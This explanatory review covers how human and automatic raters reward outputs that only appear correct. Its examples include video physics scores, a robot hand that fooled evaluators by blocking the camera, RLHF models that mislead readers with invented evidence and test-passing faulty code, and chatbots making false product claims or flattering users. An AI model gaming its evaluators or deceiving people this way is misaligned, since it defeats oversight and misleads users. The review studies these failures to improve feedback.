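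General-purpose vision-language models are not yet reliable judges of physical correctness. *Principia* (2026) tests whether they can tell physically consistent videos from ones with violations. Most did little better than guessing, and the best was right 67% of the time. Instead of relying on such models, *Principia* checks whether relationships that physical laws require hold within each generated video. This method doesn't need a judge's opinion or real footage for comparison, but it does need carefully staged scenes.

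A physics score can also be higher for videos in which little happens, since they have fewer chances to break physical laws. Hassan and colleagues tested for this by grouping videos by their amount of movement. On VideoPhy-2, Proprio's choices beat random ones by 11 points among the calmest videos but did slightly worse among the most active. On Physics-IQ, however, Proprio improved the active videos by 7 points, so its gains don't come only from reducing movement. They also note that a generator may make its videos more plausible by simplifying the requested action. A developer who trained on such a score would have to guard against this, as with the reward hacking in image models.

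### Training generators on physics

Preference training can target physics without viewers' votes. In *Hierarchical Fine-grained Preference Optimization for Physically Plausible Video Generation*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe PhysHPO, a DPO method in which a real video is the winner of each pair. They selected about 21,000 real videos that show physical events clearly. For each one, the generator made three videos from the same caption, and the one that looked most like the real video became a loser. This choice should make the comparison depend more on motion and less on style.

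The method adds three more comparisons:

- **Start and end.** The loser is a copy of the real video with its first and last frames replaced, which teaches the generator to keep objects in a consistent state.
- **Motion.** The comparison uses structural information such as optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves, instead of the pictures themselves.
- **Description.** A vision-language model edits the caption to describe the loser's mistakes, and the generator learns to associate the real video with the correct caption.

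The table shows results for CogVideoX-5B, an open video generator. PhyGenBench tests mechanics, optics, heat and materials, and VBench measures general video quality.

| Training | VideoPhy | PhyGenBench | VBench quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 | 0.45 | 83.1 |
| Ordinary DPO on the same real videos | 41.3 | 0.54 | 83.3 |
| PhysHPO | 45.9 | 0.61 | 83.7 |

PhysHPO raised both physics scores without lowering visual quality, and a smaller version of the generator improved in the same way. In a separate test, adding the motion comparison raised the VideoPhy score from 43.6 to 45.1, so it helped beyond what the whole-video comparison provided. People in a user study also preferred PhysHPO's videos for their physics, for their visual quality and overall.

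Real videos usually beat generated ones on both looks and physics, which may be why the two improved together. The experiment shows that training on physics doesn't have to make videos look worse, but it doesn't test what happens when the better-looking video in a pair has worse physics. It is also weak evidence about training on ordinary votes, because viewers didn't choose the winners.

After PhysHPO training improved its physics, the generator could still depict impossible things on request. For prompts such as a car driving through the ocean as if it were flying, it followed the request better than it did after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

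Developers can also calculate a training signal directly from motion. In *PhysCtrl*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 550,000 simulated animations of rigid objects, elastic objects, plasticine and sand. The network represents an object as 2,048 points and predicts how they will move when a force acts on it. One part of the training loss penalises errors in the points' velocity. For the three deformable materials, another penalises movement that breaks the equation for how the material stretches and rotates. A video generator then follows the predicted paths.

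Colour and lighting can't affect this loss, because it depends only on the positions of the points. The separate video generator handles appearance, so the physics network doesn't have to trade visual quality against physical plausibility. Wang and colleagues report that the finished videos beat those of existing generators on both.

*PhysVid* (2026) gives a generator extra physics-related information as it makes each video. This 1.7-billion-parameter generator scored higher on physical commonsense than the much larger Wan-14B, by about 33% on VideoPhy but only about 8% on VideoPhy-2. Both figures come from automatic raters, so they may partly reflect how the videos look.

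PhysLoop could supply more varied training data. Its developers used it to make 100,000 videos of 2,500 simulated events, changing details such as an object's mass or speed while keeping the rest of the scene the same. Annotators judged that 83% of a sample of these videos had correct physics and preserved the simulated motion. All the sampled videos had passed the system's automatic checks, so a generator trained on the full set would also learn from some faulty examples. The team has not yet trained a generator on the data.

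## Does the same gap appear in text and robotics?

People who judge videos of a robot can also reward something that only looks right. An early case comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which established much of the procedure now used to train image generators on votes. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and video games. They took 3 to 5 seconds per pair on average, about as long as an ordinary image vote.

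OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. But in another task, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the camera and the object instead, and evaluators mistakenly thought it was holding the object.

A single camera angle gives little information about depth. If a hand around a ball and a hand in front of a ball look the same on screen, evaluators have no reason to prefer the real grasp. Their votes will split evenly, the reward model will give both the same score, and training will tend towards whichever is easier to learn. Something similar happens when raters look at the guitar picture too quickly to notice the slack strings.

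More viewing time would probably not have helped the robot's evaluators, because the clip didn't contain the information they needed. OpenAI's researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Their method also collected new votes during training, which can correct a reward model's mistakes unless the voters are fooled too.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 such anecdotes, also attributes the failure to the single viewpoint. OpenAI doesn't report how often the hand did this or how many evaluators accepted it, so the case shows only that this failure can happen.

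### Confident wording hides factual errors

The closest equivalent of the glossy guitar picture in text is a fluent, confident answer that is wrong. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how much such errors affect overall ratings. One group of crowd workers rated 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error.

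The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material lowered it by much less.

Raters may care more about facts than this result suggests. Workers agreed less about factual errors (0.64) than about refusals (0.94), and unreliable labels make an effect look smaller, as with VisionReward's questions about hands. Either way, a developer who trains on the overall score gets only a weak signal about factual errors.

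The workers' ratings also showed signs of a halo effect. As an attention check, the researchers paired some prompts with answers to other prompts. Workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant but also rated them as less factual, even though an irrelevant statement can still be true.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the language models hidden instructions to write assertively, cautiously, simply or in complex language. The researchers checked some of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more errors in assertive answers. Workers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer.

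Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. Some of this correlation may be justified, since better answers may also sound more confident. But if raters mistake confidence for accuracy, training on their ratings will encourage confident wording. There is preliminary evidence of this in Llama 2, which had been through preference training and sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings.

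### Training can make wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared people's judgments with known correct answers before and after training. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They used two tasks:

- **Reading.** A model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right.
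- **Programming.** A model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

For reading, the researchers trained the model with either a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments or one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

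The table shows how often people approved outputs that were wrong.

| Training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval of wrong outputs rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading setup and by 18.3 points in programming, while the models hardly improved at the tasks.

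Lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments, used the full three minutes on the reading task, and spent slightly longer checking programs after the model's training than before (558 seconds compared with 540). But the reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so evaluators could only search for relevant parts.

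After training, the reading model made more consistent arguments and backed them with more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so students relied more on running tests. Its faulty programs often passed those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program the model wrote before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the student's first test.

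These evaluators were asked whether an output was correct, not which one they liked, and they had far more time than people usually spend voting on an image. So even a more careful check can fail if training favours outputs that pass it. For example, a generator trained on the judgments of people who only count fingers could learn to draw five-fingered hands with impossible joints.

### A flaw in the reading experiment

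In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found two serious problems with the reading task. The reward model received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it couldn't check whether an answer was right. The model in training received a passage cut so short that, according to GPT-4o, about 86–88% of questions couldn't be answered from it. A model can still learn to write more persuasive arguments when it can't find the right answer.

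Chandna and colleagues reran the training with Chatbot Arena votes. With roughly the original setup, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then used a newer model, gave both models enough of the passage and had the model reason step by step, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Access to the passage made a large difference. When they kept the other changes but again withheld the passage from the reward model and cut it short for the model in training, accuracy barely rose above guessing.

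This is strong evidence that the original reading result doesn't show what ordinary preference training usually does, but it doesn't overturn the whole study. Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators, so we don't know whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. In programming, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, considers these problems unlikely to explain most of the programming result.

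That version also includes a reply from the original team, who argue that people with limited time can't check long passages either, so a reward model without the passage is a realistic substitute for them. This is reasonable for a very hurried rater, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice, and a developer who wanted correct answers would normally give the reward model the passage.

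### Later studies of chatbots

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a case where the chatbot had the information it needed. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three options. Only the chatbot can see the full product details.

The researchers trained one chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after the customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement. An AI model played the customers during training. Then 200 people tried the finished chatbots and rated them at both points.

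| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People gave the two chatbots almost the same immediate ratings, although one gave much worse advice. That chatbot could falsely say that a television had 8K resolution, and customers had no way to know the claim was false. Showing them the outcome had the same purpose as the white lines in the robot's scene. Simulated customers gave the training feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how much human ratings would have changed the chatbot.

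Other results vary with the task. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that preference training increased both evaluators' satisfaction and the frequency of misleading language. On a shopping benchmark, half-truths rose by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. On a benchmark of political neutrality, both rose by only about 4%. In a related case, *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to its widely used GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

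Readers may also miss correct information, and a rater who misses a correction has no reason to reward it. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), participants rated the accuracy of a statement before and after reading a chatbot's response to it. Most of the ways chatbots disagreed with a false statement did not reliably make readers realise it was inaccurate.

### Citations that nobody checks

Citations can make an answer look reliable whether or not the sources support it. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from chatbots that search the web. For a sample of 800 conversations, an AI model checked whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 in a Bradley–Terry model of the votes, and irrelevant ones had 0.273. An answer with a one-unit advantage on either would win about 57% of votes,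 so voters seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. This is a correlation, and answers with more citations may also have been better in other ways.

Experts seem to judge citations more carefully. *SciArena* (2025), a voting platform for answers to scientific questions, reports that its users prefer relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from the platform, made by 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while citing a wider range of sources raised it by 1.8. In a smaller dataset of 169 comparisons, experts also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

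However, *OmniScientist* (2025) finds that the number of citations almost decided votes on literature reviews, so a scientific setting doesn't always prevent the bias. The studies differ in their voters, questions and methods, and none randomly assigned voters access to the sources. We therefore can't tell how much expertise or access contributed to the more careful judgments.

### Text is easier to check, but image faults are easier to confirm

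In each case, people lacked some of the evidence when they gave their rating, but different things revealed the fault.

| Case | Where the evidence was | What revealed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | Outside the camera's view | Lines that showed depth |
| Wrong answer about a passage | In a passage too long to read in the time | Readers with no time limit |
| Faulty program | In inputs the student didn't try | About 34 tests per problem |
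| Bad shopping advice | In details hidden from the customer | The outcome of the purchase |
| Slack guitar strings | In the picture | A closer look |

When text has a correct answer, developers can reward correctness directly. When Wen and colleagues trained models this way for comparison, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Some image faults, such as geometrically impossible shadows, allow a similar check, but no source or test can settle whether a hand is holding a guitar plausibly.

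Many image faults, such as a sixth finger, are obvious once someone points them out. With a doubtful quotation in a text answer, the reader still has to open the source to find out whether it is real. Marking faults is therefore probably more useful for images than for text, though it won't help with a shadow that is only a few degrees off.

With answer keys, researchers can also measure how often people accept wrong outputs before and after training. The image training experiments described earlier don't report this figure. To get it, researchers would have to inspect images a generator made before and after training, select the ones with structural errors, and ask new raters to judge them quickly.
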